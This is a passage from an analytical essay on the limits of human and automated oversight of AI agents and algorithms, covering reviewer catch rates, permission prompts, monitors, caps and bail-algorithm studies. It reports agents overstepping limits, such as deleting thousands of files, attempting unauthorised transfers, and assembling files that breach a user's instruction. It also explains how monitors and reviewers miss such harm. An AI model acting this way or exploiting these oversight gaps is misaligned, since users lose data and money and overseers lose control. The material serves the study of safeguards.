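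Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). This is sensible, but the user has to recognise such a change before the agent makes it. The advice would not have helped a developer who believed the agent was working on a test database.

### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

A second model that checks an agent's work adds less protection if both tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of mistakes. If the two fail independently, 1 task in 1,000 ends in an undetected mistake. But suppose all the agent's mistakes occur in the hardest tenth of tasks, where the checker misses 55% of mistakes, and that the checker would miss 5% in the other tasks. The checker's miss rate averaged over all tasks is still 10%, but 5.5 tasks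 in 1,000 end in an undetected mistake.

The chance of an undetected mistake is the product of the agent's and reviewer's average failure rates, plus the covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Ghanem argues that the covariance is likely to be positive when the models have similar training data or the same developer. Organisations can estimate it by checking whether a reviewer misses the agent's mistakes more often than mistakes from another source. Ghanem prefers fixed tests and mathematical proofs where they exist, because they do not share a language model's assumptions. These tests and proofs cover only what someone has specified, so a proof that a payment program follows its rules will not show that a rule is unfair.

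### Harmless steps that combine

Designers often combine several sorting methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if any of these conditions holds:

*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*.

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* (tau) is the lowest chance the organisation accepts, and *B* is the most the agent may spend without asking. The irreversibility condition catches an agent that is about to delete something, even when *p* is high. But the rule applies to one action at a time, so it can miss an action that is harmful only because of earlier ones.

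*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the instruction.

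Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files and data went into each new file, then compares the result with the user's original instruction. It detected 95% of violations that were visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 test runs, down from 52. With incomplete records, it detected only 64% of the combined violations.

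The record of earlier steps also helped people. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, those who saw an ordinary approval request accepted 55% of the harmful actions. The figure was 33% for those who saw a plain list of all the earlier steps and 24% for those who saw a statement of the combined consequence, so most of the gain came from having the history at all. Neither display worked better when the harm depended on a chain of several steps.

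Mistakes in long tasks often begin well before any action that would require human approval. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, often as a wrong assumption in a plan. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error was available before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. A person who reviews only the final action, such as a payment, may therefore approve it because it correctly follows the plan, without seeing that the plan is flawed.

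### One flaw in a million decisions

A flaw in a program can also turn many small decisions into one large one. Suppose the benefits agency's program makes unrelated mistakes in 2% of claims. In a year of a million claims, the total will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 20,000. Now suppose the program is normally perfect, but each year's new version has a 2% chance of getting every claim wrong. The average is still 20,000 mistakes a year, but each year there is now a 2% chance of a million mistakes.

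An agency cannot detect a fault repeated across many claims by sorting them individually, because each claim involves a modest sum, officials can reverse each refusal, and the program may assign high confidence to every decision. Robodebt likewise applied one unlawful rule in many small debt calculations. The high-stakes decision is the choice to deploy or update the program. Unlike a dangerous claim among a million ordinary ones, this decision is easy to recognise in advance, because the agency knows when it is about to release a new version. It can require human approval before each release even if it lets the program decide every claim alone.

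The size of the risk from a faulty rule depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If an agency decides 4,000 claims each working day and the rule wrongly refuses one in 20, then 200 households lose 300 euros each, a total of 60,000 euros a day. Over a month of 21 working days, the loss comes to 1.26 million euros.

### Limiting the damage when sorting fails

Because no method of sorting decisions is reliable, organisations can also limit the harm a misjudged decision can do, for example by capping total exposure. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set the limits within which a machine may act at speed, including how often. If the agency's program normally refuses 400 claims a day, the agency could hold every refusal after the 500th each day for a person to review. The faulty rule, which adds about 200 refusals a day, would push the total past this limit on its first day.

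A cap of 100 deletions a minute would also have helped in the incident reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's work. The agent could then have deleted no more than 200 files in 103 seconds. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money, which acted as an unplanned cap.

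Caps work poorly against slow harm. A fault that adds 50 wrongful refusals a day would stay under the agency's limit but affect 12,500 households in a year of 250 working days. Caps also require a quantity to count, and that quantity may not reflect the damage, since an agent that publishes one confidential file may do more harm than one that deletes a thousand drafts.

Staged release limits how many people a new program's faults can affect at first. The agency could use the program on 1% of claims, check the results, and then expand it. Ghanem would let a machine release its own software repair to a small group of users first, provided the repair has passed fixed tests and the system can automatically restore the old version. A trial on 10,000 claims would very probably include a fault that affects one claim in 1,000, and auditors could then find it. But there is a 90% chance that the trial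 would miss a fault that affects one claim in 100,000. After full release, that fault would still affect about ten households a year. A benefits agency can correct errors at that rate afterwards, but an airline could not accept failures at the same rate.

Drift and late outcomes can also make a staged release misleading. Fraudsters, for example, may not look for a weakness until the program handles enough money to make it worthwhile. A missile warning centre cannot use a staged release at all, because it cannot try out a new system on 1% of attacks first.

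Making actions reversible can limit the damage from a serious error, but restoring a system does not always remove the cause. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. None of these runs changed systems shared with outsiders. If an agent has already sent a payment or an email, restoring the agent's memory does not undo it, and the agent may send it again.

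Reversal also becomes harder as the number of decisions grows. An official can reopen one claim in ten minutes. If the agency discovered after a month that it could not trust any of the program's 84,000 decisions, reopening them all would take 14,000 hours, a year's work for more than eight full-time staff. Some households would wait most of that year for money they needed for rent.

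## Whether human reviewers catch rare errors

Sending a dangerous action to a person for review helps only if the person recognises the danger. In tests with planted errors, reviewers have caught anywhere from about 5% to more than 75% of them, and the share tends to be low where errors are rare. Because a reliable system makes few errors, its reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them.

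### The prevalence effect

Prevalence is how often wrong or harmful cases occur among those a reviewer sees. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for targets in a simulated baggage check. When the researchers cut the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1% of bags, the volunteers went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

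Players of a phone game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Training does not remove the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

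When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they say "yes". Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, can show why the demand for stronger evidence is so tempting. Suppose each bag gives the screener an impression of suspicion that can be scored. Harmless bags score 0 on average and bags with a weapon score 3, and both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The screener stops every bag that scores above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, the screener misses a share Φ(*t* − 3) of the weapons and stops a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of the harmless bags. With prevalence *p*, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

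*t* = 1.5 + (1/3) ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

| Prevalence | Threshold with fewest mistakes | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 79% | 0.007% |

If 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon, a screener who keeps the threshold at 1.5 misses 7 weapons and stops about 660 harmless bags. A screener who raises it to 3.0 misses 51 weapons and stops 12 harmless bags. The second screener makes a tenth as many mistakes overall but misses seven times as many weapons. The higher threshold is sensible only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a weapon is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, the best threshold at 1% prevalence is 1.5 again. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%, so people seem to raise their threshold part of the way to 3.0.

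This is why reviewers miss a larger share of errors when a program is more accurate. In the model, if a program's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the share of errors its reviewers miss rises from 22% to 79%. Far fewer errors still get through with the better program (0.08% of cases instead of 2.2%), but human review contributes much less to the result.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that an employer must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. It also notes that cheap AI can increase the volume of work. For example, if applications to an agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

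### Why feedback can backfire

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether reviewers improve when they are told after each case if they were right. Each compared results from the same kind of visual search when targets appeared in about half the cases and when they appeared in 30% or fewer.

When targets were rare, people were much less willing to say that one was present, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Feedback after every case increased this reluctance by nearly one standard deviation, probably because when 98 cases in 100 contain no target, nearly all the feedback confirms that "no" was correct. Summary feedback after a block of cases had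 no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger effects than large ones, which can be a sign that journals published mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Experiments with constant feedback may also exaggerate the problem for radiologists and baggage screeners, who seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

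A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands is probably closer to the laboratory condition, because each time they click "approve" and nothing bad happens, they get feedback that approving was fine.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published the largest test of such approvals in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and approved its commands as they worked. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

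The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful when auto mode failed.

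People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue or habit may explain the difference, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The study's design is a bigger reason for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the tool, compared auto mode with the way people typically click through prompts. A person who read every command would surely catch more than 13.6%, but the study did not measure how many more. The 89% also applies only to plainly dangerous commands. Auto mode did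 less well on real actions that had gone further than users wanted. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval does not keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% through.

Rarity alone cannot explain the testers' result, since Wolfe's volunteers found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence. The volunteers' only task was to look for targets, while the testers had code to finish and nobody had told them to look for danger. People who use agents at work are usually in the same position as the testers.

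*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of real accidents in which agents mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

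### Small prompts and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve permission prompts with little scrutiny.

That is plausible, but the gap between the two figures is less informative than it looks. Most commands are harmless, so the right approval rate may be close to 97%. A plan also contains many steps, and users may object to any of them. If users independently reject 3% of single steps, they will object to at least one step in a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16), without being any more attentive. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, which is little evidence that they would notice a dangerous one.

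Asking users fewer, larger questions, such as whether to approve a whole plan, can help them catch rare harmful steps. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves steps one at a time sees a harmful one 0.1% of the time, but about 5% of 50-step plans contain one, and people are better at finding things that appear 5% of the time than 0.1%. A plan also gives the user more information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays, such as plans and side-by-side comparisons of edited files, accompany the rarest kinds of approval. Most prompts show only a one-line raw command.

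An agent's plan can show only what it is set to do at the start. If instructions planted in a web page divert the agent at step 30, the user has already approved a plan that did not include the resulting actions. Plan approval therefore needs a separate check on the actions themselves.

Asking reviewers fewer questions does not help if the remaining questions are no better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action. Others set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants who used them blocked only about 40% of the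 excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of trust. This makes it risky for a developer to have an agent learn from past approvals and stop asking about whatever the user always accepts. If such an agent learned from the testers in Anthropic's study, it would let dangerous commands through.

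### Automation bias

Some reviewers miss errors because they don't look for them, while others see evidence that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway, which is called automation bias. For example, an inattentive caseworker might sign a refusal without opening the file, while a biased one might find a payslip in it that contradicts the program's figure and still assume the figure is correct. More time per file would help with inattention but might not reduce the bias. Anthropic's test cannot distinguish between the two because the reviewer clicks "approve" in both cases.

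Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) came closer to separating them in *EduPanel*. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw an AI system's scores, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own. The AI's scores included 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the original score. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

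The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to spot: the experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Only about a sixth of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the wrong score.

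The experts had made their ratings before they saw the AI's, so leaving a rating unchanged was often the right response. This makes the result mildly reassuring about automation bias. It also supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that reviewers record their own view first, although the experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start. The result is less reassuring about detection, because the experts let more than half the planted errors pass even after forming their own opinions.

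*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether the error was a false statement or an omission.

Better displays sometimes make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in court files. The share of legal requirements they judged correctly rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they usually worked faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so asking them whether they liked it would have overstated its benefit.

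### Planting test cases

Airports in many countries insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately that an image was a test, and those who miss too many in a month must retrain. Becker and colleagues had students search for letters that appeared in a small share of displays, to see whether such tests also help people find real targets. In one experiment, adding 50 test displays with feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

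The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When all the test cases contained a T, people got better at finding a T but no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the test cases drew people's gaze towards shapes like the planted ones, without making them search more of the display. A company that plants dangerous deletions as test cases may therefore make its reviewers better at catching deletions but no better at catching leaks of customer data.

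Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared the use of planted cases with the usual practice in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Using one reader per image instead of two gave each reader time to view enough planted tumours to raise the apparent prevalence from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, readers who saw the planted cases found more real targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. These readers had become more willing to say "yes" but no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one. Their readers were few and mostly students, but radiologists also face tumours that are hard to distinguish from their surroundings.

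Measuring the catch rate with planted errors can overstate it, because planting many errors makes them more common and reviewers more alert. Anthropic largely avoided this by planting one command per tester. Employers can likewise get a more realistic figure by planting few errors and spreading them across many reviewers.

### Changing what reviewers believe

Kunar and colleagues used false feedback to try to make people more alert. Volunteers looked for cancer in mammograms, 4% of which showed it. After each block of images, some were falsely told that they were missing around 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Volunteers who were told that they were doing better than average did not change. When the false feedback criticised both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

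Honest appeals had mixed results. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers. Explaining the medical importance of the task led people to miss fewer cancers. An employer could give that explanation openly, whereas staff would soon stop believing false reports about their performance.

### Adding a second reviewer

The evidence conflicts on whether using two human reviewers helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including having two people work together, and that only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite a later experiment in which double reading did reduce the effect of rarity. If rarity makes both reviewers reluctant to say that a target is present, they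 will tend to miss the same cases.

How the reviewers' answers combine also matters. Let *q* be each reviewer's chance of catching an error. If three independent reviewers vote, the majority is right with probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*),

which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below one half. Reviewers who each catch 40% of errors will catch only 35% by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this in practice. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells, 10% of them cancerous. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majorities missed more as the groups grew.

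An approval gate should let any single reviewer block an action. But if reviewers respond to approval prompts as Anthropic's testers did, even two independent reviewers would catch only about 25% of errors.

A second machine may help more than a second person if the machines make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could be numerous when several systems are combined. In the study of patient messages, the doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a human reviewer might usefully concentrate on missing information.

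### Changing the mix of cases

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a website where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the images to be labelled. They also saw test images with known answers, and received immediate feedback on those. For some participants 20% of the test images were cancerous, and for others 50%. The higher share led participants to miss fewer cancerous cells in the images to be labelled, but also to raise more false alarms.

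A statistical correction did better. Some participants gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. Their answers were systematically too low. Among images that groups of nine rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous, about three-quarters really were, even after the researchers had adjusted each person's answers separately. They therefore adjusted the group averages as well, using the formula

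ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *β*,

where *s* is the group's average, *f* is the corrected probability, and *α* and *β* are the values that best fit the test images. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 1.7, for instance, a group average of 35% becomes about 75%. With 20% of test images cancerous, simple yes-or-no votes by groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected averages missed about 9%, with false alarms of only about 3%.

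This remedy has the most impressive result, because it reduces misses without causing a large number of false alarms. It corrects for the reviewers' reluctance afterwards rather than trying to reduce it. But it needs nine opinions on every case and a stock of similar cases with known answers. A benefits agency could do this for a sample of difficult files. A programmer approving a command could not, and a missile warning centre has no data from real attacks to fit the correction.

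Organisations can also make real errors more common among the cases people review by sending them mainly cases that are likely to be wrong. The 80% correction rate in Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food assistance looks optimistic compared with most measured catch rates, but reviewers who find a real error behind most flags have little reason to stop looking. If they corrected only 60%, the combined method would still bring 24 jurisdictions below the penalty threshold, compared with 26 at the 80% rate.

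### What the catch rates mean for approval gates

An approval gate is worth having only if it prevents more loss than it costs. In the online shop, disasters cost an average of $100 per deletion, so a $20 review that catches 13.6% of them prevents an average of $13.60 in losses per deletion, which is less than the review costs.

A quick click costs much less than $20, however. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt, which costs about 27 cents at $60 an hour. Leaving aside wrongful refusals, the results for a deletion are as follows:

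| Kind of review | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick click, early in a session | 17% | $17 | $0.27 | $83 |
| Quick click, after 50 prompts | 5% | $5 | $0.27 | $95 |
| Careful review | 75% (assumed) | $75 | $20 | $25 |

Even the tired click saves more than it costs, but it leaves nearly all the risk in place. The careful review is a better use of money than the early click if it catches more than about 37% of disasters. With the best display Hossain and colleagues tested, participants caught 76% of harmful requests. But half the requests in that experiment were harmful, so reviewers of real deletions, which rarely are, would probably do worse. The same participants refused 14% of harmless requests. If each wrongful refusal costs the shop $50, that adds about $7 per deletion, and the careful review is still worthwhile. If each costs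 $2,000, that adds about $280, and no catch rate could justify the review.

If one routine command in 100,000 causes $1,000 of damage, the average loss is one cent per command, so a 27-cent approval click would be wasteful even if people caught every error. Frequent prompts may also make people miss more of the serious errors. If 50 prompts cause a user's catch rate to fall from 17% to 5%, reviewing the next deletion prevents $12 less in expected losses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly concludes that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Routine commands are better left to automatic checks so that people can focus on high-stakes actions such as deletions.

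Whether the benefits agency should check every refusal is harder to decide. Checking is worthwhile if caseworkers catch more than a third of the wrongful refusals, which make up about 5% of the total. In the laboratory, people searching for targets that rare often find 60% or more, but the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught at most a third of the errors, which would be too few. The agency could measure how many its caseworkers catch by planting a few wrongful refusals among the files of many caseworkers before it assigns a large staff to the work.

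When approvals are rare, the reviewer is less likely to be tired or to click from habit, but has little practice, and nobody can measure the catch rate well. An officer who stops all ten false alarms in ten drills might still miss a quarter of false alarms in the long run. Even a very low catch rate can justify requiring human approval when the possible loss is huge. A government therefore has good reason to keep an officer between its warning computers and its missiles, even if the officer would stop only a few false alarms, but the officer's presence does not justify accepting less reliable computers.

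## Whether human overrides make decisions better

A reviewer who catches errors can still make decisions worse overall by overturning correct ones. If a caseworker reverses 10 wrongful refusals and 40 sound ones in a month, the caseworker may have caught most of the wrongful refusals, but the agency ends up with 30 more wrong decisions than it would have had without the review. Finding out whether overrides help requires comparing what happened after them with what would have happened if the automated decisions had stood.

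### The outcome nobody sees

Auditors can check a decision on a benefits claim by reopening the file and working out what the law required. Bail decisions are harder to check. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk of releasing that person. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have jailed, the court learns whether that person misses a hearing or gets arrested again. But when the judge overrides the algorithm to jail a defendant, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released.

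Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that judges may have jailed some defendants because of something the score leaves out. Those defendants might therefore have behaved differently from released ones with the same score.

Strictness also makes it hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is dangerous may still override it because she wants to jail more people. Fewer of the people she releases may then commit crimes, even if she is no better than the algorithm at predicting who will.

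Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around both difficulties. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, where 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The court's shift system gave judges cases almost as a lottery would, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. The method has four steps:

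1. Take all defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again.
2. Draw a line through the points and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Because the judges saw similar defendants, the end of the line estimates how the whole group would have behaved if released.
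3. Repeat this for many cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at many different release rates.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them misbehave, a rate of 17.5%. If the 80 with the lowest risk scores from the algorithm would have included only 12 who misbehaved, or 15%, the judge did 2.5 percentage points worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm but was stricter or more lenient would show no difference.

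Researchers can conclude much more with the lottery than without it. When Angelova and colleagues ignored it and tried the best and worst assumptions about jailed defendants, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

### Sixty-two bail judges

In a study by Angelova and colleagues, an algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing. On average, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate, or about 300 more offences and missed hearings a year. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

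The judges chose whom to release so poorly that releasing everyone might have lowered the misconduct rate. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have misbehaved if released. The 9% is rough, because the 14.7% could be off by two points either way.

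The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes bail easier to study than sentencing, where a judge may also want to punish or deter. The judges may still have had a goal other than a low overall misconduct rate, such as preventing violence more than missed hearings. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

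Luck does not explain the differences between judges either. On average, a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups did not differ noticeably in experience, sex, race or political party, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

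The better judges seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat to others, even though that flag did predict misconduct. The better judges relied less on cash bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

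The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although the defendants in those shifts had nothing to do with the crime. The better judges' release rate did not change.

Angelova and colleagues also built a model that used the recorded facts to imitate each group of judges' usual decisions. The better judges outperformed their model, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which means that departing from their usual patterns made their decisions worse. Meehl's studies likewise found that people often combine facts less reliably than a formula does, but here a minority of judges had useful knowledge that was missing from the formula.

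These comparisons are only suggestive. The estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group if there was more than a one in ten chance that she outperformed the algorithm. Some judges in that group probably did not outperform it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a different algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomised trial. The judge either released people on a signed promise to return or required them to deposit cash, and saw the PSA's recommendation only in cases chosen at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

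Nobody can count how many people had to pay cash bail needlessly, because nobody saw how those people would have behaved on a signed promise. But the trial's lottery makes it possible to calculate how much the recommendations changed that number. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each half would behave well if released on a signed promise. Without recommendations, the judge releases 520 people who then behave well. With recommendations, the judge releases 500 such people. Needless cash bail is therefore imposed on 20 more people with recommendations than without, whatever the unknown number is.

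Seeing the PSA's recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, though it raised the judge's rate of agreement with the PSA from about 70% of cases to 75%. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each half, the trial could have missed a change in accuracy of a few percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25% of cases when working without the PSA. Even on the assumptions most favourable to the PSA, following it automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it than the judge did. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts. These are interim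 results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

### How both results can hold

Most judges in the first study would have done better to follow the algorithm, but following the algorithm in the second would have made decisions worse. The courts and algorithms were different, which may be enough to explain the results. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn any information the algorithm lacked.

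The two studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including how harsh they were. An algorithm can win the first test and lose the second. In this invented example, 15 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released:

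| Who decides | Released | Released and misbehave | Jailed needlessly | Total errors | Total if each release error counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 12 | 17 | 29 | 53 |
| Algorithm, as lenient as the judge | 80 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 41 |
| Same algorithm, stricter cutoff | 60 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 45 |

The algorithm ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, and at the same release rate it wrongly releases fewer defendants and wrongly detains fewer. With a stricter cutoff, it makes more total errors than the judge. A court can fix that by changing the cutoff, without giving judges more freedom to override the algorithm.

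The last column shows that the answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing someone who misbehaves is three times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, even the strict algorithm beats the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for missed hearings, their Wisconsin data clearly favour the judge only if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the data clearly favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent offence. Many people would think a violent offence more than three times as bad as needless cash bail, and for them the trial is inconclusive. The data did not clearly favour the PSA at any weighting the researchers tried.

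Neither study justifies a general rule about judges and algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found mixed results across the wider research, with at most modest effects when courts introduced risk scores. They found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

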